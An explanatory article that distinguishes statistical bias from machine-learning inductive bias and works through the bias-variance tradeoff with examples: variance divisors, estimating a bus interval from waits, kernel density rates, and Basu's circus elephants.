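# Statistical bias and inductive bias: how the two meanings relate and where they part

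## What statisticians and machine-learning researchers mean by bias

In statistics, bias is the difference between the average estimate a method produces and the true value. In machine learning, inductive bias is anything that leads a learning program to choose one generalization over another when both fit the data. Every learning program needs inductive bias, because past data alone never determine what comes next. Statistical bias is a kind of error, so a statistician who hears that a program has a strong bias may take this as a criticism when the engineer was describing a design choice.

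### Statistical bias and the two parts of an error

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. Suppose a researcher wants to know the average height of the adults in a city but can measure only some of them. One estimator is to add up the measured heights and divide by the number of people measured. Another, though a poor one, is to take the tallest person's height and subtract ten centimeters. The same estimator can produce a different number, called an estimate, for each sample, depending on who was measured.

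Statisticians judge an estimator, a rule for computing an estimate from data, by imagining that they apply it to many fresh samples of the same size. The estimates vary from sample to sample, while the true value, θ, stays fixed. The long-run average of the estimates is the estimator's expected value, written E[T] for an estimator T. Statisticians rarely draw these repeated samples and instead use probability theory to calculate the outcome. The statistical bias of the estimator is E[T] − θ. Its variance, E[(T − E[T])²], is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average rather than from θ.

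An estimator is unbiased if its statistical bias is zero for every possible true value, a condition stated explicitly in lecture notes from Purdue University. A rule that ignores the data and always answers 170 centimeters has no variance in any city, and no statistical bias in a city where the average height is 170. But it is not an unbiased estimator, because in a city of taller people its answer would be too low by the same amount every time.

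What a user of the estimator mostly cares about is how far the estimates fall from the truth. The usual measure is the mean squared error, E[(T − θ)²], and it splits exactly into the two quantities above. Write m for E[T]. Then:

T − θ = (T − m) + (m − θ)

(T − θ)² = (T − m)² + 2(T − m)(m − θ) + (m − θ)²

E[(T − θ)²] = E[(T − m)²] + (m − θ)² = variance + (statistical bias)²

The middle term is absent from the last line because m − θ is a fixed number and T − m averages to zero. Course notes from the University of Washington give the same derivation under its common name, the bias-variance decomposition.

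Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, uses an imaginary poll to show how bias and variance contribute to squared error. The Emperor of China is 200 cm tall, and a pollster asks random Americans to estimate his height. If every American believes he is 180 cm tall, every answer is 20 cm too low and every squared error is 400. Suppose instead that their beliefs still average 180 cm but have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 cm, with one American answering 190 and another 170. The errors are −10 and −30, which still average −20, but the squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500. The extra 100 is the variance. It appears because squaring makes the error that grew by 10 cm add more to the average than the error that shrank by 10 cm takes away.

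Averaging reduces only the scatter. If the pollster averages the answers of k independent respondents, the variance falls to 100/k and the expected squared error falls to 400 + 100/k. The error is 450 for two respondents and 401 for a hundred, and it stays above 400 however many respondents there are.

### Unbiased estimators and consistent estimators

Repeating the poll would not remove its error, but "error that repetition does not remove" is too loose a definition of statistical bias. A researcher with extra data could average the estimates from many samples of the same size or compute one estimate from a larger sample, and for some estimators only one of these removes the error.

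The standard example is estimating a population's variance, as distinct from the variance of the estimator. The natural rule is to add up the squared distances of n observations from their sample mean and divide by n. Suppose a fair coin has 0 on one face and 2 on the other. The true mean is 1, and every toss lands exactly 1 away from it, so the true variance is 1. Two tosses have four equally likely outcomes, (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2), for which the rule gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, an average of one half.

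The rule underestimates the variance because it measures distances from the sample mean, which lies at the centre of the observations and so is closer to them, on average, than the true mean is. Meila (2025), in *Appendix to Lecture Notes 0*, shows that if the true variance is σ², the rule gives σ² − σ²/n on average for a sample of size n. That is half the true variance at n = 2 and two thirds at n = 3. Stephenson (2005) uses the n = 3 case to show how severe the underestimate is in very small samples.

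Now suppose someone tosses the coin 2,000 times and applies the same rule to those tosses in two ways. The first is to split the tosses into 1,000 pairs, apply the rule to each pair, and average the results. The average will be near one half, and a million more pairs would only bring it closer to one half. The second is to apply the rule once to all 2,000 tosses as a single sample. The expected answer is then 0.9995, and it approaches 1 as the sample grows.

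Statistical bias is a property of an estimator at a given sample size, so repeating a small experiment and averaging the answers never removes it, but estimating once from a larger sample sometimes does. An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true value as a single sample grows without limit. The divide-by-n rule is consistent, even though it is biased at every sample size. According to the University of Washington notes, an estimator whose mean squared error goes to zero must be consistent. By the decomposition, it is enough to check that the statistical bias and the variance both go to zero.

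An estimator can also be unbiased without being consistent. Suppose the researcher measuring heights estimates the average from only her last measurement. This estimator has no statistical bias, because the expected height of a randomly chosen person is the population average. But the estimate varies as much after a million measurements as after one.

In the Emperor poll, the average answer is neither an unbiased nor a consistent estimator of the Emperor's height. The answers center on 180, so a larger sample only gives a more precise wrong number. But the same average is an unbiased and consistent estimator of Americans' average belief about his height. A statement about statistical bias must therefore specify the quantity being estimated, as well as the estimation rule and the source of data.

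### Inductive bias

In machine learning, a learner is a procedure that takes training examples and returns a rule for predicting new ones. For example, it might take emails marked as spam or not spam and return a rule for sorting future emails. For any finite set of examples, many rules fit every example but give different predictions for new ones, so something has to determine which rule the learner returns.

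The computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced the machine-learning sense of "bias" in 1980. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) quotes his definition as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the training examples. "Consistency" here means that a rule fits the examples and is unrelated to consistent estimators in statistics. Gordon and desJardins use "bias" more broadly, for any factor that influences which hypotheses a learner defines or selects, including the requirement that a hypothesis fit the data. Mitchell's narrower definition is more useful for a comparison with statistics because it isolates what the learner adds to the data.

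In their example, a learner has to work out which toy blocks stay put on a table, and it can perceive each block's size, color and shape. It sees a small blue cube stay where it is and a small red sphere roll off. If the learner prefers to explain things by size and color, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. If it uses shape alone, it concludes that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both conclusions fit the two observations, but they lead to opposite predictions about a small blue sphere, and the prediction based on shape is right.

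The two learners also differ in whether evidence can override their preference. *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms* (Dietterich and Kong, 1995) distinguishes an absolute inductive bias, which rules out some hypotheses, from a relative one, which ranks hypotheses but leaves them available. The learner that may use only shape has an absolute bias. It cannot conclude that red blocks are unstable, whatever the evidence, because that rule lies outside its hypothesis space, the set of rules it can return. The learner that prefers size and color to shape has a relative bias, so it could still use shape if the examples required it.

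The terms vary by source. *Decision Tree Learning*, a set of course notes from Montana State University, calls absolute bias "restriction" or "language" bias and relative bias "preference" or "search" bias, and generally recommends preferences over restrictions. Gordon and desJardins make nearly the same distinction, between the language in which a learner can state hypotheses and the order in which it searches through them. An absolute inductive bias can cause errors that more data will not correct, so caution is reasonable. Such a bias also narrows the search, which a learner with few examples may badly need.

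Mitchell later restated the definition in more logical terms in a textbook. A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that would have to be added to the training data for the learner's predictions to follow by deduction. Yudkowsky's essay *Inductive Bias* (2007) explains this with swans. After seeing its first swan, which is white, a rigid learner predicts that the next one will be white too. The prediction does not follow from that observation alone, but it would if one added the premise "All swans are the same color". That premise is the learner's inductive bias, and the prediction is only as reliable as the premise. The premise need not be written into the program. It describes how the program generalizes, and an outsider could work it out from the program's behavior.

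The older definition is broader. Many learners favor some hypotheses over others without relying on anything that could be written down as a premise. A ranking of hypotheses, or a prior (a probability distribution over the possibilities, held before seeing the data), describes these learners more naturally. Yudkowsky prefers the prior as the general account.

### One word, two histories

The statistical term is older than the machine-learning one by most of a century. According to the University of St Andrews' *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (B)*, A. L. Bowley wrote of "biased errors" and "unbiased errors" in 1897, in a paper on how the accuracy of an average depends on the accuracy of the figures that go into it. His unbiased errors had an expected value of zero, which is close to the modern sense. Miller and Verduin (2003), in *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the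 Words of Probability & Statistics*, trace "unbiassed estimate" to a 1925 book by R. A. Fisher and "estimator" to a 1939 paper by E. J. G. Pitman, who used it in a narrower sense than today's. Fisher had also introduced "consistency" in 1922, for a statistic that gives the right answer when computed from the whole population. In 1930, Harold Hotelling gave perhaps the first rigorous statement of the definition in terms of ever larger samples.

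A speaker in the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* complained that "unbiased" sounds like praise, so listeners do not notice that it is a technical term. The speaker suggested "expectationally hitting" as a neutral substitute, but it did not catch on. The complaint reflected a serious concern that being right on average may not be what anyone wants. For example, a shoe shop owner guessing what the next customer will ask for gains nothing by aiming at the average of men's and women's shoes.

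In 1980, Mitchell used "bias" for a different idea, and it is not obvious why he chose the word. Yudkowsky says he does not know, but guesses that it was either because inductive bias is systematic, as statistical bias is, or because judging before the evidence is in resembles prejudice.

His essay does distinguish the two meanings concisely. Statistical bias is a systematic direction in errors, and inductive bias is a systematic direction in how beliefs change. In the swan example, two people see the same white swan. The one who assumes that swans are all alike expects the next to be white, while the one who has heard that the park keeps one white swan and one black one expects the next to be black. They have revised their expectations in opposite directions, although neither has yet made an error.

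Yudkowsky argues that inductive biases are like other beliefs, in that true ones help and false ones are worse than nothing. He considers statistical bias always bad in itself, though one may accept some of it to reduce another problem. The decomposition supports his view of statistical bias, since squared bias can only add to the mean squared error. It doesn't show how often the tradeoff is worth making, which is what most of the practical disagreement is about.

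As a first approximation, the two biases differ in what one has to know to find them. Finding a learner's inductive bias requires knowing only the learner, while finding its statistical bias also requires knowing the truth. This contrast is less helpful for understanding how the two are connected. Dietterich and Kong call the statistical sense "more precise, but not entirely unrelated", and they apply it to learners by treating the prediction at each point as an estimate. The statistical bias at a point is the learner's average prediction there, over many training sets of the same size, minus the true value. Their example is a learner that can return only straight lines when the true curve is a sine wave. The average of its lines misses the bumps, whichever training sets are drawn. The restriction to straight lines is an absolute inductive bias, and it causes statistical bias at the bumps.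 If the true curve were a straight line, the same learner, fitting by ordinary least squares, would have the same inductive bias but no statistical bias.

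## A variance, the top of a range and a density curve: when biased estimators get closer sooner

A learner that can return only straight lines has statistical bias when the true curve bends. Statisticians sometimes choose an estimator they know is biased, and they often defend the choice by saying that it "converges faster" than the unbiased alternative. That phrase can mean two things, and in some problems the faster convergence has little to do with the statistical bias.

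### Two meanings of "converges faster"

For many estimators, the mean squared error is close to C/nᵃ when the sample size n is large, where C does not depend on n and the exponent a gives the convergence rate. One estimator can beat another by having a smaller C at the same rate, or by having a larger a, which makes its error shrink faster as n grows.

An estimator with error 0.8/n needs a fifth less data than one with error 1/n to reach the same accuracy, whatever the sample size. An estimator with error 10/n² is worse than the 1/n estimator for samples smaller than 10, but at n = 1,000 its error is a hundred times smaller, and its relative advantage keeps growing with n.

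The square root of the mean squared error roughly measures how far a typical estimate is from the truth. Halving this typical error takes four times as much data if the mean squared error shrinks like 1/n, but only twice as much if the mean squared error shrinks like 1/n².

### Dividing by n − 1, n or n + 1

The usual correction to the variance estimator divides the sum of squares by n − 1 instead of n. This makes the estimator unbiased for any distribution with a finite variance, but it does not necessarily bring the estimates closer to the true variance.

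Suppose the data come from a normal distribution with variance σ², and write S for the sum of the squared distances of the n observations from their sample mean. S/σ² then has a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The only facts needed about that distribution are its mean, n − 1, and its variance, 2(n − 1). From these, Giles (2013), in *variance estimators that minimize mse*, derives the error of S/k for any divisor k:

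statistical bias = σ² (n − 1 − k)/k

variance = σ⁴ × 2(n − 1)/k²

mean squared error = σ⁴ [2(n − 1) + (n − 1 − k)²]/k²

In units of σ⁴, the squared variance, the three divisors give:

k = n − 1: 2(n − 1)/(n − 1)² = 2/(n − 1)

k = n: (2n − 2 + 1)/n² = (2n − 1)/n²

k = n + 1: (2n − 2 + 4)/(n + 1)² = 2/(n + 1)

For ten observations, the errors split up as follows.

| Divisor | Squared statistical bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
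|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (n − 1) | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 10 (n) | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.190 |
| 11 (n + 1) | 0.033 | 0.149 | 0.182 |
| 12 (n + 2) | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.188 |

The divisor n + 1 gives the smallest error at every sample size. MIT's *Methods of Estimation* (2013) proves this by writing c for 1/k, which turns the error into the parabola (n² − 1)c² − 2(n − 1)c + 1, whose lowest point is at c = 1/(n + 1).

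The Toronto statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal gives a small example of how some statistical bias can reduce error. The true value is 8, and an unbiased estimator returns 6 or 10 with equal probability, so its mean squared error is 4. Multiplying every estimate by 0.95 changes the possible results to 5.7 and 9.5. The variance falls from 4 to 3.61 and the squared statistical bias rises from 0 to 0.16, so the mean squared error falls to 3.77. Shrinking the estimates by a small enough fraction lowers the error because the variance falls roughly in proportion to that fraction, while the squared statistical bias grows only with its square.

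How small the shrinkage has to be to reduce error usually depends on the unknown true value. If the true value were 8,000 and the estimator returned 7,998 or 8,002, multiplying by 0.95 would make the estimates about 400 too low. The variance of a normal distribution, σ², is an exception. The scatter of its estimates grows in proportion to σ², so the same multiplier is best for every σ².

The convergence rate is the same for all three divisors, since each error approaches 2/n. Dividing by n + 1 gives an error of 2/(n + 1), which the unbiased rule would need n + 2 observations to match. The statistical bias therefore reduces the error as much as two extra observations would, at any sample size.

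Rosenthal concludes that he will teach students to divide by n because it is simpler and gives a smaller error than dividing by n − 1. He is right about the error for normal data. For other data, which divisor gives the smaller error depends on how often extreme values turn up, which statisticians measure by the fourth moment, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean. For ten tosses of the earlier coin, which has faces 0 and 2 and a true variance of 1, Rosenthal's general formula gives an error of 0.022 for the unbiased rule, which divides by 9, compared with 0.028 when dividing by 10 and 0.048 when dividing by 11.

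By contrast, the exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, needs a divisor larger than n + 1. For ten observations, Giles's formula gives a best divisor of 16.4, rather than 11. Giles warns that for several distributions the best divisor depends on the quantity being estimated, so nobody could use it. Choosing n + 1 requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and a sample of ten provides little evidence about whether that assumption holds.

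Another correction works without knowing the distribution's shape. Dudley (2013), in *Inadmissibility of the sample variance*, proves Yannis Yatracos's theorem that multiplying the unbiased estimate by (n + 2)(n − 1)/(n(n + 1)) reduces the mean squared error for every distribution with a positive variance and a finite fourth moment. The unbiased estimate is therefore never the best by this measure, although the guaranteed improvement is tiny. For ten observations, the multiplier is 0.982, and the error falls from 0.222 to 0.215 for normal data and from 0.0222 to 0.0218 for the coin.

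According to Shinozaki, n + 1 is the best divisor for normal data among rules that stay consistent under changes of unit and origin, but Charles Stein found a better rule in 1964. Stein's rule, an early case of shrinkage, takes the smaller of S/(n + 1) and the sum of the squared observations divided by n + 2. The second number is smaller only when the sample mean is close to zero, and any other value fixed in advance could replace zero.

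These results all use squared error, which favors low estimates. A variance estimate can be too low by at most σ² but too high by any amount, so squared error penalizes high estimates more. Another standard measure for this problem is entropy loss, r − log r − 1, where r is the estimate divided by the true variance. Entropy loss grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero, and the best divisor under it for normal data is n − 1.

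Unbiasedness also helps when someone plans to average many estimates. Suppose several laboratories each take ten readings with instruments that have different means but the same scatter, and a researcher averages their variance estimates. With m laboratories, the unbiased rule has error 0.222/m. Dividing by n + 1 gives 0.149/m + 0.033, because averaging does not reduce the statistical bias. The biased rule therefore has the smaller error only when there are one or two laboratories.

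But the benefit applies only to the quantity for which the estimator is unbiased. Cook points out in *Biased estimators* that the square root of an unbiased variance estimate is a biased estimate of the standard deviation. With two tosses of the 0-and-2 coin, dividing by n − 1 gives variance estimates of 0, 2, 2 and 0, which average to the true value of 1. Their square roots are 0, 1.41, 1.41 and 0, which average 0.71, but the true standard deviation is 1.

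### The top of a range

In the variance problem, statistical bias makes the error smaller but doesn't change the rate at which it shrinks as the sample grows. In the next problem, a biased estimator seems at first to have a better rate.

A bus runs exactly every θ minutes. A passenger who does not know θ arrives at random times, records each wait, and wants to estimate θ from n waits. The waits are uniformly distributed between 0 and θ, meaning every length in that range is equally likely.

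The average wait is θ/2, so twice the sample mean is an unbiased estimator of θ. A single wait has variance θ²/12, and the mean of n waits has variance θ²/(12n). Doubling the mean multiplies its variance by four, so the estimator's mean squared error is θ²/(3n).

Another estimator is the longest wait so far. It can never exceed θ, so it is biased downward. The n waits cut the range into n + 1 gaps with the same expected length, and the longest wait falls short of θ by one gap, or θ/(n + 1) on average. Rumsey, in *Uniform Estimation*, derives its variance, nθ²/((n + 1)²(n + 2)). Adding the squared statistical bias gives:

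θ²/(n + 1)² + nθ²/((n + 1)²(n + 2)) = 2θ²/((n + 1)(n + 2))

With 100 waits, the mean squared error is 0.00333θ² for the doubled mean and 0.000194θ² for the maximum, about 17 times smaller. If the bus runs every ten minutes, the typical error is about 35 seconds for the doubled mean and 8 seconds for the maximum. The ratio grows with more data, because the doubled mean's squared error shrinks like 1/n and the maximum's like 1/n². The doubled mean needs 1,717 waits to be as accurate as the maximum is with 100.

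The better rate comes from using the maximum, and the statistical bias makes the estimate less accurate. The passenger can remove the bias by multiplying the maximum by (n + 1)/n. The rescaled maximum has an error of θ²/(n(n + 2)), or 0.000098θ² for 100 waits. That is about half the error of the raw maximum, and it shrinks at the same 1/n² rate.

The maximum does well because the long waits contain most of the information about θ. A two-minute wait is almost equally likely whether the bus runs every 10 minutes or every 10.1, yet the doubled mean gives it as much weight as a wait of 9.9 minutes. The doubled mean can even be lower than a wait the passenger has already recorded, which is a common kind of failure in unbiased estimators.

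A very small statistical bias still helps in theory. Rumsey's formula for the multiple of the maximum with the smallest mean squared error simplifies to (n + 2)/(n + 1) times the maximum. Its mean squared error is θ²/(n + 1)², which for 100 waits is θ²/10,201, compared with θ²/10,200 for the unbiased version. Rumsey also simulated 100,000 samples of 20 observations with θ = 1.

| Estimator | Unbiased? | Mean squared error, in units of θ² | Value at n = 100 | Rumsey's simulation at n = 20 |
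|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × sample mean | yes | 1/(3n) | 0.003333 | 0.01664 |
| Maximum | no | 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)) | 0.000194 | 0.00432 |
| Maximum × (n + 1)/n | yes | 1/(n(n + 2)) | 0.000098 | 0.00227 |
| Maximum × (n + 2)/(n + 1) | no | 1/(n + 1)² | 0.000098 | 0.00226 |

The method of removing the bias also matters. Rumsey's simulation included a jackknife correction, which recomputes the maximum with each observation left out in turn and uses the changes to estimate the bias. It removes nearly all the bias but adds so much variance that its error, 0.00415, is only slightly lower than the raw maximum's.

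*Comparing Estimators* works through a whole-number version, the German tank problem, in which an army estimates how many tanks its enemy has from the serial numbers of the n tanks it has captured. When n is more than four, the corrected maximum beats the raw maximum whenever the enemy has more than n + 2 tanks. If the army has captured nearly all the tanks, the highest serial number is probably exactly right, and the correction overshoots.

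The 1/n² rate assumes that waits are spread evenly up to a sharp limit. If one bus in a thousand is very late, the longest recorded wait will eventually be far above θ, and collecting more data makes this more likely, but the doubled mean would barely change.

### The height of a density curve

Both problems so far assumed the shape of the distribution and left only one or two numbers unknown. Now suppose a statistician assumes much less, taking the density f to be continuous, and wants to know its height at a point y. A density is a curve for which the area under the curve over any interval is the probability that an observation falls there.

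In this problem there is no unbiased estimator to compare with. Rosenblatt proved in *Remarks on Some Nonparametric Estimates of a Density Function* (1956) that no estimator satisfying mild technical conditions can be unbiased at every point for every continuous density. Suppose such an estimator existed. The area under the estimated curve between a and b would then be an unbiased estimator of the probability that an observation falls in that interval. The only unbiased estimator of that probability that ignores the order of the observations is the fraction of the sample in the interval, so the area and the fraction would have to agree for every a and b. They cannot, because as b moves to the right, the fraction jumps by 1/n whenever b passes an observation, while the area grows without jumps.

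The result depends on how many densities the statistician allows. Seheult and Quesenberry (1971) note in *On Unbiased Estimation of Density Functions* that Rosenblatt did not need to assume continuity, and that earlier writers had found unbiased estimators for some families related to the normal distribution. In those cases, a stronger inductive bias makes zero statistical bias possible by ruling out every curve outside the family.

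Without such a family, the natural approach is to look at nearby observations. Rosenblatt's simplest estimator is the number of observations within a distance h of y, divided by 2nh, the sample size times the width of the window. This is a kernel density estimator, and h is its bandwidth. Other versions give more weight to closer observations.

The estimator's expected value is the average height of f across the window. Near y, the height at a distance u is approximately:

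f(y + u) ≈ f(y) + u f′(y) + ½u² f″(y)

The middle term cancels because the window extends equally far on both sides. The average of u² across the window is h²/3, so the curvature f″ produces a statistical bias of approximately h² f″(y)/6. At a peak, the window includes lower parts of the curve on both sides, so the estimate is too low on average.

For the variance, note that each observation lands in the window with probability p, which is about 2h f(y). The count has variance np(1 − p), or approximately 2nh f(y) when the window is narrow. Dividing by (2nh)² gives a variance of approximately f(y)/(2nh). Putting the two parts together:

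mean squared error ≈ h⁴ f″(y)²/36 + f(y)/(2nh)

A wider window increases the first term and reduces the second. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives the best bandwidth:

h = [9 f(y)/(2 f″(y)²)]^(1/5) × n^(−1/5)

At this bandwidth both terms shrink like n^(−4/5), and so does the error. The squared statistical bias makes up a fifth of the total.

The standard normal curve has height 0.3989 at zero, and f″(0) = −0.3989. These values give a best bandwidth of about 0.65 for 100 observations and 0.26 for 10,000. The errors in this table are exact for those bandwidths and do not use the approximations above.

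| n | h | Average estimate | Squared statistical bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.3725 | 0.000697 | 0.001478 | 0.002175 |
| 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.3945 | 0.000020 | 0.000060 | 0.000080 |

With a hundred times as much data, the typical error falls from about 12% of the true height to about 2%, and the mean squared error is 27 times smaller. At the n^(−4/5) rate, it would be 40 times smaller, and at a 1/n rate, 100 times smaller. The n^(−4/5) rate applies to large samples, but at n = 100 the window holds almost half the data, so treating it as narrow is a poor approximation.

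The statistician could nearly eliminate the statistical bias by choosing a tiny window. With 100 observations and h = 0.001, the average estimate is correct to six decimal places. But in 92% of samples no observation falls in the window and the estimate is 0. In nearly all the others, one observation does and the estimate is 5. With 10,000 observations and h = 0.00001, the statistical bias is even smaller, but the estimate is still 0 or 5, with practically the same probabilities as before. If h keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, the bias goes to zero but the estimate never converges.

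A fixed bandwidth fails in the opposite way. With h = 0.65, the estimate converges to 0.3725 instead of the true density as the sample grows. *A Review of Kernel Density Estimation with Applications to Econometrics* (2012) states that, for consistency, h must go to zero and nh must grow without limit. The window has to narrow slowly enough that the number of observations inside it keeps rising.

The same review points out the practical difficulty that the best bandwidth depends on the curvature of the unknown density. Rosenblatt accepted that users would have to guess it.

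Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off*, show that no estimator can avoid the tradeoff in a closely related problem, recovering the height of a curve at a point from noisy observations. If the curve has about two derivatives, the worst variance multiplied by the square root of the worst statistical bias is at least a constant divided by n. In the kernel calculation, the variance has order 1/(nh) and the square root of the statistical bias has order h, so their product has order 1/n for every h, and no other method can improve on that order. Forcing the statistical bias to shrink faster than the best attainable error makes the variance too large to attain that error. *Lower bounds for the trade-off between bias and mean absolute deviation* (2023) adds that fitting models with more parameters than observations doesn't avoid the tradeoff either.

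Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber also explain why the bus problem was easier. A model with a few unknown numbers has many observations for each, and often has an unbiased estimator with a finite variance. A curve has in effect infinitely many unknown heights, so an estimate of one height must use data from nearby points, which causes statistical bias when the heights there differ. But in another large problem, estimating a long list of numbers that are mostly zero, they find that a method can reach the best rate without balancing squared statistical bias against variance.

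The bandwidth with the smallest error has a drawback for anyone who wants a margin of error as well as an estimate. In large samples, its statistical bias is half the standard deviation of the estimate, and this proportion stays the same as the data grow. An interval that accounts only for variance and is meant to contain the truth 95% of the time will contain it about 92% of the time. *On the Effect of Bias Estimation on Coverage Accuracy in Nonparametric Inference* (2015) makes the general point that the error-minimizing bandwidth leaves too much statistical bias for valid inference. A common remedy is to use a smaller bandwidth, which increases the error of the estimate but brings the interval's coverage closer to 95%.

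### How smoothness assumptions set the rate

The kernel calculation assumed that the density has a well-behaved second derivative, which gave the h² in the statistical bias and therefore the n^(−4/5) rate. If the density is only continuous, the bias still goes to zero as the window narrows. But *A quantile-copula approach to conditional density estimation* (2007) notes that finding the estimator's convergence rate requires further assumptions.

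Rosenblatt ended his paper by asking whether any estimator could achieve an error of order 1/n. Boyd and Steele's *Lower Bounds for Nonparametric Density Estimation Rates* proved that no estimator's squared error, added up over the whole curve, can shrink faster than 1/n. Farrell's *On the Best Obtainable Asymptotic Rates of Convergence in Estimation* (1972) found limits for estimating the curve's height at a single point, which vary with the assumed smoothness. Stone's *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators* (1980) gave a general formula for the best rate.

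The idea behind such limits is that a density may have a bump too small for the sample to reveal. Let p measure the assumed smoothness, with p = 1 for a limit on the slope and p = 2 for a limit on the second derivative. A bump of width w can then have a height of at most about wᵖ, because a taller one would have to rise too steeply or bend too sharply. It changes the expected number of observations beneath it by about n × w × wᵖ. By chance alone, that number varies by about √(nw). The bump is therefore lost in the noise if:

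n w^(p + 1) < √(nw), or equivalently w < n^(−1/(2p + 1))

The tallest bump that can go undetected has a height of about n^(−p/(2p + 1)). Because the data cannot reliably distinguish the density with this bump from the one without it, any estimator must often be wrong by about half the bump's height for at least one of them. Squaring this error gives a lower limit of about n^(−2p/(2p + 1)) on the mean squared error. Stone makes this argument rigorous and shows that an estimator can achieve this rate.

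| Assumption about the density | Best rate for the squared error | Reduction in error from 100 times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Limited slope (p = 1) | n^(−2/3) | 22 times |
| Limited second derivative (p = 2) | n^(−4/5) | 40 times |
| Limited fourth derivative (p = 4) | n^(−8/9) | 60 times |
| Known shape with a few unknown numbers | usually 1/n | 100 times |

So the answer to Rosenblatt's question is no if the statistician assumes only a limited second derivative. The rate gets worse when each observation has several measurements. With ten measurements and p = 2, Stone's formula gives n^(−2/7), so a hundred times more data reduces the error by a factor of less than four.

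These are guarantees for the hardest density that the assumption allows, and a particular density may be easier. An estimator must also use an assumption to benefit from it. Rosenblatt's estimators, whose weights are never negative, stay at n^(−4/5) even if the density has four well-behaved derivatives. Reaching n^(−8/9) requires some negative weights to cancel the effect of the second derivative, and the estimated density may then be negative in places.

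Assuming that a density is smooth is an inductive bias, because any finite sample is also compatible with a density that has a tall spike between two observations. The window applies this assumption by using observations near y to estimate the height of the curve at y. As with the straight-line learner, the resulting statistical bias depends on how much the true curve bends.

A stronger assumption can make an estimator's error shrink faster as the sample grows, but the estimator can converge to the wrong value if the assumption is false. Suppose the statistician assumes that the density is normal, estimates its mean and variance, and uses the height of the fitted curve at zero as the estimate. If the true density is the standard normal, the mean squared error is about 0.0008 for 100 observations and 0.000008 for 10,000. The window estimate's errors were nearly three and ten times as large,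 respectively. If the true density is instead an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1, centered on −2 and 2, its height at zero, in the dip between the two humps, is 0.054. The fitted normal curve peaks there, and its height converges to 0.178 as the sample grows. The window estimate converges to 0.054 if its bandwidth narrows at the right speed.

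## Weighing one elephant to estimate fifty: unbiased estimates that ignore what is known

Assuming that a density was normal gave a small error when the assumption was true and a lasting one when it was false. An unbiased estimator seems to avoid this risk, because its average is right whatever the truth is. The Indian statistician Debabrata Basu thought that the harm from insisting on unbiasedness could far outweigh this benefit, and he made up an example about a circus to show why.

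### Basu's elephants

Basu (1971), in *The Circus Example*, describes a circus owner who needs a rough figure for the total weight of his 50 elephants before he ships them. Weighing an elephant is hard, so he plans to weigh only one, Sambo, and multiply the result by 50. His records from three years earlier show that Sambo, a middle-sized elephant, had the average weight of the herd, and the trainer thinks he still does.

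The circus statistician correctly objects that this plan cannot give an unbiased estimate, because always weighing Sambo gives no information about the other 49 elephants. They compromise on a random draw that picks Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the others with probability 1/4900. The draw picks Sambo, and the owner gets ready to multiply his weight by 50, but the statistician tells him that the proper estimate is 100/99 times Sambo's weight. The statistician loses his job after explaining that if the draw had picked Jumbo, the big elephant, the proper estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

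He was using the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952 and is still common in survey work. It divides each measured value by that unit's probability of being selected, then adds the results. A person with a one-in-ten chance of selection therefore stands for ten people. By the same reasoning, Jumbo stands for 4,900 elephants in a herd of 50, and Sambo stands for 1.01.

The proof that this is unbiased takes one line. Write yᵢ for the weight of elephant i and pᵢ for its probability of selection. The estimate is yᵢ/pᵢ with probability pᵢ, so:

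E[T] = Σ pᵢ × (yᵢ/pᵢ) = Σ yᵢ = the total weight

The probabilities cancel whatever the elephants weigh, provided that each has some chance of selection.

Basu gives no weights, so suppose that Sambo and one other elephant weigh 4 tonnes each, 19 weigh 3 tonnes each and 29 weigh 5 tonnes each. The true total is 210 tonnes and the average is 4.2 tonnes, so Sambo is now slightly below average.

| Elephant weighed | Probability | Horvitz-Thompson estimate (tonnes) | Owner's estimate, 50y (tonnes) |
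|---|---|---|---|
| Sambo (4 tonnes) | 99% | 4.04 | 200 |
| One of the 3-tonne elephants | 0.39% | 14,700 | 150 |
| The other 4-tonne elephant | 0.02% | 19,600 | 200 |
| One of the 5-tonne elephants | 0.59% | 24,500 | 250 |

The Horvitz-Thompson estimates average exactly 210 tonnes, but none of them is close to that. *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) shows this by plotting the two estimators on a logarithmic scale, where the unbiased one is far from the truth in every possible sample. Its typical error is about 2,100 tonnes, or ten times the weight of the herd. The owner's rule has a statistical bias of −9.9 tonnes and a typical error of 11 tonnes.

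Repeating the draw improves the statistician's estimate very slowly. A hundred draws would have a 37% chance of all picking Sambo, which would leave the average estimate at 4.04 tonnes. He would need about 36,000 draws to match the accuracy of the owner's single weighing, while weighing each of the 50 elephants once would give the exact total.

In the story, the statistician defends his estimate with a theorem that singles out the Horvitz-Thompson estimator within a large class of unbiased estimators. The theorem doesn't help the owner, because his rule is biased and therefore outside that class.

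Other unbiased estimators have the same main defect. If Jumbo gained one tonne, the average of any unbiased estimator would have to rise by one tonne. The estimate can depend on his weight only when he is in the sample, which happens on average once in 4,900 draws, so it must then rise by 4,900 tonnes. The statistician can add a constant for each elephant, as long as the constants, weighted by the selection probabilities, average to zero. This lets him start from the old records, adding 1/p times the change in the weighed elephant's weight to the old total. Suppose the old total was 200 tonnes, Sambo has not changed, and the others have each gained about 204 kilograms. The estimate is then 200 tonnes if Sambo is weighed and 1,200 if any other elephant is. This estimator is unbiased, and its typical error of about 100 tonnes is much smaller than 2,100, but still nine times the owner's.

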